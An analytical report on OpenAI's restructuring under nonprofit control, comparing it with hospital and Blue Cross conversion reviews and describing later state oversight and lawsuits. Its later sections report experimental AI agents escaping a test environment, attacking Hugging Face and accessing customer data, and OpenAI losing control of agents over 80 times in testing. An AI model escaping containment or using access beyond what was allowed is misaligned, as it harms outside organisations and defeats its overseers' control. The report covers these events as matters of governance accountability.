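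In June 2026, OpenAI's foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be funding their parts of the project with company money. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid too, the foundation's money saved shareholders that expense without providing any additional public benefit.

### Keeping control or becoming independent

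The argument for keeping control starts from OpenAI's mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the true mission is "for AGI to go well for humanity", whoever builds it. A foundation can pay for safety research, but it can't buy the power to stop a leading developer from releasing a dangerous model. The OpenAI Foundation has that power through its safety committee. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed.

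OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have produced something closer to a conversion foundation. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers over the company. The nonprofit would have hired its own leaders and staff to work on health care, education and science. That might have made it a more independent grantmaker, but the plan would have abandoned the part of the mission that money can't replace.

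OpenAI's Taylor also made a financial argument, writing that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation will have for its philanthropy. He has been right so far, since the foundation's stake gained roughly $70 billion in its first year by Not For Private Gain's estimate. But with its wealth concentrated in one company, the foundation would also lose heavily if the company's value fell. A 10% fall from the stake's value at the end of 2025 would cost the foundation $14 billion, or 14 times the minimum it planned to spend in a year.

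Supporters of an independent foundation doubt that shared directors can put the mission first. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the charity and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She contrasted this with the California health foundations, which each had their own governance. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". At least one grant suggests that the foundation has more freedom than these critics describe. PICO California, part of the coalition that has campaigned for stricter oversight of OpenAI, received $450,000 with no unusual limits on its advocacy and planned to keep campaigning.

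The foundation could sell its ordinary shares and still control the company's board through its special ones, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Their coalition wants it to diversify in case AI valuations fall. Selling gradually after a public offering would give the foundation money to spend, and its finances would depend less on the share price when it has to decide whether to delay a product.

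Reclassifying the charity as a private foundation would impose the 5% payout rule, but it would also subject the charity to the 20% limit on voting stock, which could force it to give up some of its power over the company. A binding agreement with the states on minimum spending would avoid that problem.

A separate board would be the most useful change. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the companies behind widely used diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. Most of the OpenAI foundation's other directors could attend company meetings as non-voting observers, as Kolter and Christiano already do. That would help address OpenAI's reasonable worry about fragmented governance, since directors who never attend may know too little to oversee the company.

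## Approving, refusing or attaching conditions

A regulator examines the board's decision, the price and the plans for the proceeds, then approves the deal, refuses it or approves it with conditions. Hospital laws set out this stage in the most detail. The Urban Institute lists hospital conversion statutes in 32 states, but its entry for Iowa is a general rule on filing corporate documents.

### How California reviews a hospital sale

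The hospital starts the review by filing a notice, which works as an application. The California Department of Justice requires the hospital to attach every contract and explain why its board wants the deal. The hospital must also show how it valued its assets, how it looked for buyers and why it ruled some out. It must disclose any personal benefit to directors, staff or doctors, report whether its buildings meet earthquake standards, and supply five years of figures on charity care, meaning free or discounted treatment for people who can't pay. *Surviving the AG Conversion Process*, a guide for hospital managers from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warns that the paperwork fills several large binders.

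The notice is public, except for trade secrets and any other information for which the case for secrecy clearly outweighs the case for disclosure. The hospital must mark what it wants to keep confidential and give reasons, and the attorney general decides. The hospital must post the public version on its website within 24 hours of filing.

The attorney general then has 90 days to decide and can sometimes take 45 more. The 90 days don't start until the notice is substantially complete, so a hospital that leaves out awkward documents delays the decision.

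If the hospital has more than 50 acute care beds, or the deal could significantly affect access to care, the attorney general commissions an independent study. It covers emergency and reproductive services, charity care, staffing, and treatment for patients on Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. It also covers alternatives, including closing the hospital. A sale that cuts some services may still be better if the hospital would otherwise shut. Davis Wright Tremaine put the cost of a study at close to $100,000.

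The attorney general must hold at least one public meeting in the hospital's county, with 14 days' notice. Any study must be available to the public at least ten days before the meeting.

The California Legislature lists ten factors for the decision. Most of them concern four questions:

- Is the price fair, and has anyone manipulated it?
- Does any insider gain from the deal?
- Will the proceeds serve the hospital's charitable purpose?
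- What will happen to patients' access to care?

The attorney general must also consider the public interest and the effect on cultural interests that the hospital serves. None of the ten factors requires a refusal. In Maryland, by contrast, a low price or an unlawful bonus was enough to require the commissioner to reject CareFirst's sale. California's one absolute rule is that the attorney general can't consent if the seller restricts the medical services the hospital may provide. For example, a religious hospital could not sell on condition that the buyer never offers sterilisations there.

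This discretion lets the attorney general approve a flawed deal with conditions that address its flaws. State policy is to require at least five years of emergency and other essential services, plus a minimum amount of charity care based on the hospital's past levels. Davis Wright Tremaine tells buyers to expect conditions lasting five to ten years, which usually include taking Medicare and Medi-Cal patients, making promised investments and filing yearly compliance reports.

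Some conversion laws don't mention conditions. In December 2002, North Carolina's insurance commissioner asked the state's attorney general whether he could impose them on Blue Cross. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Conversion Plans* (2003) replied that the power to approve a conversion includes the lesser power to approve it on conditions, as long as each one serves a goal of the statute. But if the company broke a condition, the commissioner probably couldn't turn it back into a nonprofit, and the state would have to sue for compliance. A regulator who doubts that a company will keep its promises therefore has good reason to refuse the conversion at the outset.

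### Consent and a promise not to object

A nonprofit hospital in California can't sell until the attorney general consents in writing, but an ordinary charity can close its deal after the 20-day notice period if he does nothing. A "statement of no objection" is his promise not to go to court against a deal that the parties could complete without it. Investors want that promise because a lawsuit could tie up their money for years, and this gives the attorney general bargaining power.

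The two systems also differ in who has to persuade a judge. A hospital that is refused approval has to challenge the decision in court, where judges usually defer to the regulator's findings of fact. Court rulings on insurance commissioners' refusals in Kansas and Washington illustrate this deference. An attorney general who objects to an ordinary charity's deal has to sue and prove the case.

### Kansas refuses a sale at a fair price

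In February 2002 Kathleen Sebelius, the Kansas insurance commissioner, refused to let Anthem buy the state's Blue Cross plan for $190 million because she expected the sale to harm customers. No charitable assets were at stake. As the Kansas Supreme Court's *Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Kansas, Inc. v. Praeger* explains, the plan had become a mutual insurer in 1992 and paid about $75 million to charity to end its obligations. The proceeds of the sale would have gone to policyholders, along with $131 million from the company's surplus, the money it held beyond what it owed. Sebelius found these terms fair and found that no insiders would profit.

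One concern was that the company would be financially weaker. Its surplus would drop from $286 million to $155 million after the payment to policyholders. Anthem kept less money in its subsidiaries than the Kansas plan did, so Sebelius expected the surplus to fall further, to between $90 million and $112.5 million.

Her other concern was premiums. The plan was losing money on individuals and small employers, and Anthem would want to make a profit on them. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which her department's review team had hired, estimated that Anthem would have to raise these customers' rates by 14% beyond the normal rise in medical costs to reach a modest profit by 2005. The sale itself accounted for about 7%, because the plan already intended to break even by then and would have had to raise rates too.

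Anthem and the plan challenged the refusal in court, and Judge Terry Bullock overturned it that June. He pointed out that the surplus would stay above the legal minimum, and that Kansas law didn't allow an insurer to subsidise one group of customers at another's expense. He also noted that the commissioner had to approve rate increases and payouts from surplus, so the harm she feared could not happen without her permission.

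In August 2003 the Supreme Court reinstated the refusal. The justices held that an acquisition can be bad for the public even if the company meets every legal minimum, and that enough evidence supported the commissioner's forecasts. Reviewing rates is a poor substitute for blocking a sale, though Bullock's point about permission is serious. A commissioner can reject an excessive increase, but probably can't make a shareholder-owned insurer break even forever. Anthem gave up on Kansas because it had "no other legal recourse", its spokesman said in KFF Health News' *Kansas Supreme Court Upholds Ruling Blocking Sale of BlueCross BlueShield of Kansas*.

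### Washington refuses Premera

Mike Kreidler, Washington's insurance commissioner, refused Premera's conversion on 15 July 2004, after a two-week hearing in May. He had admitted more than two dozen outside people and organisations as parties. According to Consumer Reports' 2004 review of Blue Cross conversions, he sorted them into five groups, each with a lead lawyer who could cross-examine witnesses.

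Premera had no buyer and planned to give all its initial stock to two new foundations, one for Washington and one for Alaska, which would sell the shares for an estimated $500 million to $700 million. *Premera v. Kreidler*, a Washington Court of Appeals decision, describes the restrictions on those shares. The foundations would have had to reduce their combined holding to below 80% of the company within a year, 50% within three years and 5% within ten, even if the share price was low. Premera's independent directors would have cast most of the foundations' votes through a trust. The company also planned to sell up to $150 million of new shares at the same time, which would have reduced the foundations' percentage.

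Kreidler found that shares with these limits were worth less than the company's fair market value. Premera's experts testified that the restrictions would make the shares more valuable, and Premera said it only had to hand over the stock as it was, like someone giving away a house with a mortgage. North Carolina's conversion law would have helped Premera, because it conclusively presumed that a foundation receiving all of a plan's stock had received full value. Kreidler's approach is better, because a foundation that can't vote its shares or choose when to sell them has less than an ordinary owner.

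Washington's conversion law covered only hospitals, so Kreidler relied on insurance law, which let him block a change of control that was unfair to subscribers and against the public interest. He also pointed to Premera's articles, which left its assets to nonprofits if it dissolved, and to its letters promising full value. Premera replied that the law allowed him to refuse only if the company would fail to qualify for registration or if competition would suffer. The judges thought this absurd, since he would then have to approve a company with incompetent managers as long as it had enough competitors. They upheld his use of fair market value without deciding whether Premera was a charity, so Washington avoided the argument that Texas had lost in 2003.

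Kreidler also expected premiums to rise in eastern Washington. Keith Leffler, an economist working for his staff, calculated that Premera had 90% of the market for individuals and small groups in 14 counties there. Premera's economist, Thomas McCarthy, put its share at 28% by counting the whole state and including employers that insure their own workers. The judges treated this as a dispute between experts for the commissioner to settle.

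Premera had a reason to want capital, because its reserves were among the lowest of any Blue Cross plan. In 2002 they were 406% of a regulatory benchmark, and the national association started monitoring plans when their reserves fell to 375%. But Premera's reserves reached 433% by the end of 2003 without a share sale, and Kreidler noted that they would have been higher if the company had not spent so much trying to convert. The Seattle Times' *State rejects Premera Blue Cross' for-profit plan* (2004) put that spending at $35 million, or 65% of the previous year's net income. About $20 million of it reimbursed the state for consultants and other costs. When a state charges a nonprofit insurer for such a review, the insurer's subscribers pay instead of taxpayers.

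Alaska's insurance director left more room for a deal. Two weeks after Kreidler's refusal, Fetters (2004) reported in *Premera ponders Alaska for-profit decision* that Premera could not convert unless it changed its proposal. Premera appealed the Washington ruling and lost in April 2006 (The Spokesman-Review, *Premera appeal rejected*).

Both refusals were popular, and both commissioners were politicians. Sebelius was governor of Kansas by the time the state Supreme Court ruled, and Kreidler was running for re-election when he turned Premera down. Commissioners' political interests are one reason to want written findings and an appeal, which both companies got.

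### Deals that companies withdrew

North Carolina's Blue Cross plan applied to convert around the start of 2002. According to ThinkAdvisor's *North Carolina Blue Files Conversion Plan* (2002), the insurance commissioner had to hold at least three public hearings, and both he and the attorney general had to approve the conversion. The plan withdrew its application on 8 July 2003 after spending $18 million.

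That same day, regulators released a consultants' report estimating that the company would have to raise premiums by $562 million over five years to meet its profit target. The report also estimated that about 13,800 more people would be uninsured on an average day in 2006. By comparison, the proposed foundation might have given away $175 million over five years. Executives called the consultants' figures hypothetical and said that nobody could value the foundation in advance. According to INDY Week's *Blue Cross change course*, they said they withdrew because regulators were going to publish confidential business information and impose rate caps and oversight of executive pay that competitors didn't face. The insurance department's spokeswoman said the company had never explained specifically why it needed capital.

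The company's complaint about competitors has some merit, because capping one insurer's rates can leave it unable to cover rising costs. But the company, unlike its competitors, was asking the state to let it take over a nonprofit's business.

Elevance Health, formerly Anthem, agreed in January 2023 to buy Louisiana's Blue Cross plan for $2.5 billion. The parties paused the deal that September and revived it in December. Like the Kansas plan, Louisiana's was a mutual insurer. The sale needed approval from the insurance commissioner and two thirds of the policyholders who voted.

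Most of the money, about $3 billion, would have gone to a new foundation or trust. The insurer's letter to those policyholders, reproduced in the Louisiana Senate's *Oversight Report on the Proposed Acquisition of Blue Cross Blue Shield* (2024), offered them about $308 million in total, or just over $3,000 per policy. Their share was therefore about 9%, yet the commissioner could approve the conversion only if it served their "best interests", and a gift to public health does little to meet that test. The payment per policy also implies only about 100,000 eligible policies, although the insurer had 1.9 million members. Many members were presumably covered through an employer's policy and would have received nothing directly.

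Healthcare Dive reported worries about the proposed sale of Louisiana's Blue Cross insurer to Elevance Health, including higher premiums, how the parties would divide the proceeds and how the foundation would operate. *Louisiana's Blue Cross division cancels $2.5 billion sale to Elevance Health* (Fischer, 2024) described a report by two Senate committees as highly critical. The insurer withdrew just before a hearing set for 14 February 2024. Commissioner Tim Temple said in a statement carried by the Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge that "serious questions" remained and that the withdrawal ended his review. He never ruled, so he left no findings for another state to use. Both companies said they still wanted a deal.

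### What OpenAI agreed to in California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had no power to refuse OpenAI's recapitalization as Sebelius and Kreidler had refused the deals they reviewed. He obtained terms through the 2025 memorandum instead. Most of its clauses describe how the OpenAI Foundation will control the new company.

That control comes from Class N shares. While the foundation holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments, so it is unclear whether anyone else can remove them too. The foundation must approve in writing any sale of the company or of material assets, any change to the company's mission or governance guidelines, and any new Class N shares. The company also needs the foundation's approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for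 some Class B shares.

The foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. It would presumably have to notify the state first, but it would not need the state's consent.

The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. The California Attorney General secured a promise that the nonprofit's mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which is narrower than a promise never to change it. The nonprofit would have to notify the state before changing the company's mission. The memorandum doesn't require the same notice for a change to the nonprofit's own mission, so general charity law would have to cover that.

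On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The memorandum doesn't define a safety issue. The rule clearly covers a decision to delay a model because it might help someone build a weapon. It is less clear whether it covers cutting the safety research budget or starting a product line that makes later restraint expensive.

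The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety, and OpenAI must give the state a copy of the contract. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings and see the same information as its directors. The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but he has no veto over the change.

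Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Kreidler objected to a similar arrangement at Premera, where someone who worked for a customer paying up to $56 million could have counted as independent. OpenAI's memorandum defines independence more strictly, ruling out any relationship that could compromise a director's judgement, but the board still decides whether, for example, an executive of one of OpenAI's large customers qualifies.

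The foundation can use the company's research, models and staff free of charge, to the extent it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, its board decides. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, given partly by the company's compliance chief.

Several clauses keep the state informed:

- Public reports: the company must report on progress towards its mission at least once a year.
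- Meetings: the company's senior staff must be available to the attorney general every quarter, and members of a foundation board committee twice a year.
- Advance notice: the foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- Costs: the attorney general can hire experts to review deals that require this notice, and the foundation pays the reasonable cost.

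The notice clause is better than California's general notice rule in one respect, because a change of control triggers it no matter what share of the charity's assets is involved. The memorandum also has no end date, whereas conditions on hospital transactions usually expire. OpenAI can't terminate the memorandum without the state's agreement.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object, provided that OpenAI's information was complete and its circumstances did not materially change. He also relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum contains no finding by him on the price, and it reserves all his rights.

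### Delaware's statement

The Delaware Department of Justice announced eight commitments. Seven cover control, the identical mission, safety decisions based only on the mission, the committee's powers, its chair, the second separate director and access to the company's technology. The eighth is advance notice of significant governance changes, though the announcement does not specify how many days.

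All eight of Delaware's conditions have a counterpart in California's memorandum, which adds the public reports, the regular meetings, the independent majority and the reimbursement of costs. Delaware's wording is slightly stronger on the nonprofit's mission, which it says will "remain in place after the recapitalization". California's terms are easier to check because the public can read the signed agreement, while Delaware's announcement only summarises what Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured.

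### What a hospital review would have added

A California hospital worth a few million dollars gets a more public review than OpenAI did:

| | Sale of a large California hospital | OpenAI's recapitalization |
|---|---|---|
| State's decision | Written consent, conditional consent or refusal | Agreement not to object |
| Length of review | Up to 135 days from a complete notice, unless both sides agree to more | About 18 months, by Bonta's account |
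| Public meeting | At least one | None |
| Application | Hospital posts it online, without trade secrets | No duty to publish it |
| Outside experts' reports | Attorney general must publish them | Neither state published a valuation |
| Independent study of public effects | Required | Not required |
| How long the terms last | Usually five to ten years | No end date |

The most important thing missing from the OpenAI review was a public impact study like those done for hospital conversions. It would have examined how the new structure might affect decisions on releasing risky models, and critics could have responded before the states agreed to anything. The two state offices had far longer than a hospital review allows, so they may have done such work themselves, but outsiders can't judge its quality.

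Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation" but did not say why it was private. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general likewise cited "extensive negotiations", along with concessions on safety, charitable assets and staying in California.

No statute required a hearing, and the health care cases suggest some reasons for private talks. Publicity can expose trade secrets, and North Carolina's Blue Cross plan withdrew its conversion proposal partly to avoid disclosure. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also had little formal power, and companies may concede more in private. During private talks, OpenAI did give up its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

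Still, hospital law lets applicants ask to redact trade secrets, so the rest of the review can stay public. The two states could have held a meeting on OpenAI's revised plan between May and October 2025, or published a valuation with the sensitive figures removed.

Finding time for a meeting would be harder if the foundation ever proposed to give up control. If Bonta's successor gave the public the 14 days' warning that hospital law requires, only a week of the 21-day notice period would remain for the meeting, the experts' work and any lawsuit. The attorney general could gain some time by demanding more documents, because an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed.

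## Checking that the conditions are kept

After a conversion closes, the regulator has to find out whether the new owner is keeping its promises, and make it comply if it isn't. The owner holds most of the information, and the charity that negotiated the promises has often dissolved or become a foundation with other work to do.

### The tools

Most regulators start with regular reports from the owner. These are cheap, but the owner writes them and can leave out bad news. A regulator can also require an independent monitor, who inspects records, visits sites and interviews staff. The buyer normally pays the monitor, so the regulator should choose the monitor and receive the findings directly.

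A penalty works only if it costs the buyer more than breaking the condition saves. Suppose a buyer has promised to keep open a maternity ward that loses $4 million a year. If the fine for closing it is $1 million, the buyer saves $3 million in the first year by closing it. A fine of $20,000 for every day the ward stays shut would come to $7.3 million a year, so keeping the ward open would cost less.

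A buy-back right lets the old charity or its foundation repurchase the business if the buyer breaks a major promise or decides to sell. It is most useful as a threat, since few grantmaking foundations could run a hospital. A foundation may also be unable to afford its old hospital if it has to pay full market value and has already given away much of the sale money.

Courts can order an owner to do what it promised, but judges don't want to run a hospital day by day, so the promise has to be specific enough for them to tell whether the owner has kept it. Somebody also needs the right to sue. Most of the hospitals GAO studied in the 1990s left enforcement to the new hospital's own board.

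Massachusetts and Rhode Island both provide for three years of monitoring after a for-profit company takes over a nonprofit hospital. In Rhode Island, the health department and attorney general check the conditions at the buyer's expense. The Massachusetts attorney general has negotiated a longer monitoring period in at least one large deal. Three years is long enough to catch a buyer that cuts services as soon as it takes over, but too short to catch one that slowly loads a hospital with debt. Conditions on hospital sales also often last five to ten years, so monitoring can end while they are still in force.

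### Caritas Christi and Steward

Caritas Christi, a Catholic system of six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts, was short of money and had an underfunded pension plan. In 2010 it sold itself to Steward Health Care, a company that the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management had set up to buy it. The deal was worth about $895 million, including $400 million that Steward promised to invest in the hospitals. Attorney General Martha Coakley approved the sale on conditions that limited closures and resale for the first few years, and her office monitored the company for five years instead of three.

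That monitoring ended in late 2015. Within a year, Steward sold its Massachusetts hospital buildings to a property company, Medical Properties Trust, for about $1.2 billion and leased them back. The hospitals then had to pay rent on buildings they had owned. Steward used the proceeds to pay its investors and expand into other states.

Steward also stopped giving its audited accounts to the state's health data agency. The agency fined the company, but the fines were small, and Steward went to court instead of handing over the documents. State officials therefore knew little about Steward's worsening finances.

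Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024, with about 30 hospitals in eight states and liabilities of roughly $9 billion, most of them future rent. Two of its Massachusetts hospitals closed that August, including Carney Hospital in Boston, which had belonged to Caritas. The state had to help pay to move most of the others to new owners.

The conditions worked as Coakley intended, but they expired before the decisions that mattered most. Better conditions might not have saved every hospital. Caritas was in poor shape in 2010 and might have closed some of them sooner without a buyer, and it is hard to blame one approval for what happened over the next 14 years. But a lasting requirement that Steward get the attorney general's consent to sell the buildings would have given the state a say in the 2016 sale. In January 2025 Massachusetts tightened its oversight of private equity in health care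 and barred new licences for hospitals that lease their main campus from a real estate investment trust.

### Mission Health and HCA

North Carolina's dispute over Mission Health began while the buyer's promises were still in force. In 2019, HCA, the hospital chain formerly called Columbia/HCA, bought the nonprofit Asheville system for about $1.5 billion, which went to a new foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust. Josh Stein, the state's attorney general, agreed not to object after HCA strengthened its commitments. HCA would keep providing a list of services for ten years, an independent monitor would check compliance, and the attorney general could enforce the terms in court.

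In December 2023 Stein sued HCA, alleging that it had broken its promises on emergency and cancer care because Mission's main hospital no longer had the staff to provide them properly. Patients waited for hours in the emergency department, and most of the cancer doctors had left. Soon afterwards, federal inspectors found that conditions in the hospital had put patients in immediate danger, and HCA had to submit a plan to fix the problems.

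HCA answered that it had promised to provide the services and was providing them. The contract listed emergency care and oncology but did not set a standard of quality, and the monitor had not found a breach. HCA countersued and asked the court to declare that it had complied.

HCA's reading is natural for a contract that consists of a list, but it would mean that an emergency room with one doctor satisfies the promise, which can't be what Stein thought he had obtained. He could have avoided the argument by including measures such as staffing levels or waiting times. Having a monitor didn't help much, because checking that a service exists doesn't show whether it is adequately staffed or how long patients wait.

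### What can be checked at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California never expires, so it avoids the problem Massachusetts had with Steward. It is more exposed to the problem North Carolina had with HCA, because it doesn't define the "safety and security" issues on which the company's directors must consider only the mission. It relies mainly on reports, meetings and advance notice, and has no standing outside monitor.

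The fullest public check on OpenAI's first year comes from two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. Their review, which Not For Private Gain (2026) published in September, goes through the agreements with California and Delaware point by point and rates 20 commitments:

| Rating | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters, control through Class N shares, the mission, publication of OpenAI's Charter, the safety committee's power to halt releases |
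| Presumed compliant | 8 | Includes meetings with the states, advance notice and directors' training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission, staff and resources for the nonprofit, a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
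| To be determined | 2 | The second nonprofit-only director, the annual public report |

Even these critics did not find that OpenAI had clearly broken any commitment, but they could confirm compliance with only five of the 20. They presumed compliance with eight more, largely because they saw no sign of a breach, and several of those depend on documents or meetings that OpenAI keeps private. For example, the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its right of approval is not public, so outsiders can't tell what the committee may approve or whether the contract is still in place. The state should have a copy, and its lawyers may know much more than outsiders do.

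One rating has since changed. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the foundation's board in September, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director.

The best evidence that the foundation uses its power comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, that its requests for more data had held up releases "many other times", and that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony deserves weight because it was sworn. But without the dates, the models or the reasons, it is impossible to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

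The rating on resources rests on weaker evidence, which is that the nonprofit has no publicly known oversight staff. The company could be lending employees to the committee under its private services agreement without announcing it, but they would then be checking their own employer.

The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, and to follow it in carrying out the mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI still has the promise on its website but has said little about how it would keep it. A regulator would find the promise very hard to enforce, since OpenAI would decide which competitors qualified.

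OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by September, and it is unclear whether the company has published one since. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover the committee's interventions, staff and budget, and how directors handle their duties to both boards. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could disclose much less and still comply.

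### Whether the mission changed

*OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring. *Not For Private Gain*, also written by critics, rates the company compliant on the mission and says it has announced no change since then.

OpenAI's older tax returns gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its return for 2024 used a different sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which left out the word "safely". OpenAI had already been using that sentence in its Charter since 2018, and repeated it in a June 2026 policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026).

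A charity's description of itself on a tax return doesn't amend its founding documents. The memorandum ties the company to the nonprofit's mission as it stood at the recapitalization, and OpenAI can't remove the memorandum's separate safety clauses by rewording a form. The legally binding mission therefore did not change. The critics still have a point about the signal the new wording sends, because a nonprofit that wanted to stress safety would be unlikely to drop the word.

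The mission statement alone also gives a regulator little to enforce. It would be nearly impossible to prove in court that a particular product doesn't benefit humanity, whether or not the statement includes the word "safely".

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was meant to be closed and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected and reported the attack.

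OpenAI had earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain cites the company's own account, in which staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July.

These decisions concerned safety, so the review rates the company potentially noncompliant with the mission-only rule. But the rule governs directors, and employees seem to have made the decisions. To prove a breach, a state would need to show that the directors knew about the problem and let the tests continue for financial reasons, not just that they were careless or misjudged the danger.

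Nobody outside OpenAI has established what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The attack began in an internal test, so the committee's power to halt a release would have been no use if managers had not told it about the earlier escapes. The committee can also review the company's safety practices during development, but it can act only on the information it receives.

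The company's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe, dated from April 2025 and didn't mention the committee's new powers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with EU rules and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the second framework. But that framework largely covers models released to outsiders, so it may not apply to what happens in an internal test.

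OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing some training and testing, publishing a technical report, and promising stronger isolation and monitoring. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the company also asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, though its own reforms remained voluntary.

### Letters and subpoenas

*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan 2026) reported in June that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and the protection of children on ChatGPT. By November, at least eight states had sued the company over harm to users.

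The Hugging Face attack brought in officials concerned with how OpenAI develops its models. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 others wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and told him to preserve all records of the attack and earlier incidents. They asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could control the tests, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. They suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

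Unlike these states, California and Delaware had a memorandum to enforce, but they also used their general investigative powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena, about a year after allowing the restructuring.

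The use of subpoenas suggests that the memorandum's quarterly meetings are not enough. The state can ask questions at them, but an official who wants internal emails and test records needs the power to compel their production.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

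The complaint also reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the rest may have been minor, because "lost control" can cover anything from an agent reading a forbidden file to an attack on another company. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide the details that would show how serious they were, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

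The suit relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements to customers. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

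The size of the penalties would depend on how a judge counted violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company investors had valued at $852 billion. If the judge counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Either way, the court orders would probably matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

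OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

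Pusateri is right that the problem is not OpenAI's alone, since Anthropic and Meta models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. But that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. Pusateri's account of constructive engagement is also hard to reconcile with the state's complaint about redactions, and a court may have to decide which is accurate.

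### Why California did not sue under charity law

Bonta had spent 18 months reviewing OpenAI as a charity and could have accused the foundation of neglecting its mission, but the laws named on the complaint's first page are unfair competition and nuisance law. He has not explained the choice publicly, but there are several likely reasons.

The attack harmed outsiders. Charity law protects a charity's assets and purpose, and Hugging Face was neither part of OpenAI nor a beneficiary with a special claim. Nuisance law fits a danger to the public much better.

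A charity case would also be harder to prove than a claim that OpenAI misled customers. The directors' duties fall under Delaware law, and the business judgment rule would shield many of their decisions. Bonta would need board minutes and emails, and he says OpenAI has been withholding documents. For the customer claim, he can compare OpenAI's public promises with what it did.

The remedies differ too. In a charity case, a court might remove directors or order them to repay losses to the foundation, but neither would directly make the test environments safer. If Bonta argued that the foundation couldn't control the company, he would also cast doubt on a structure he had accepted a year earlier.

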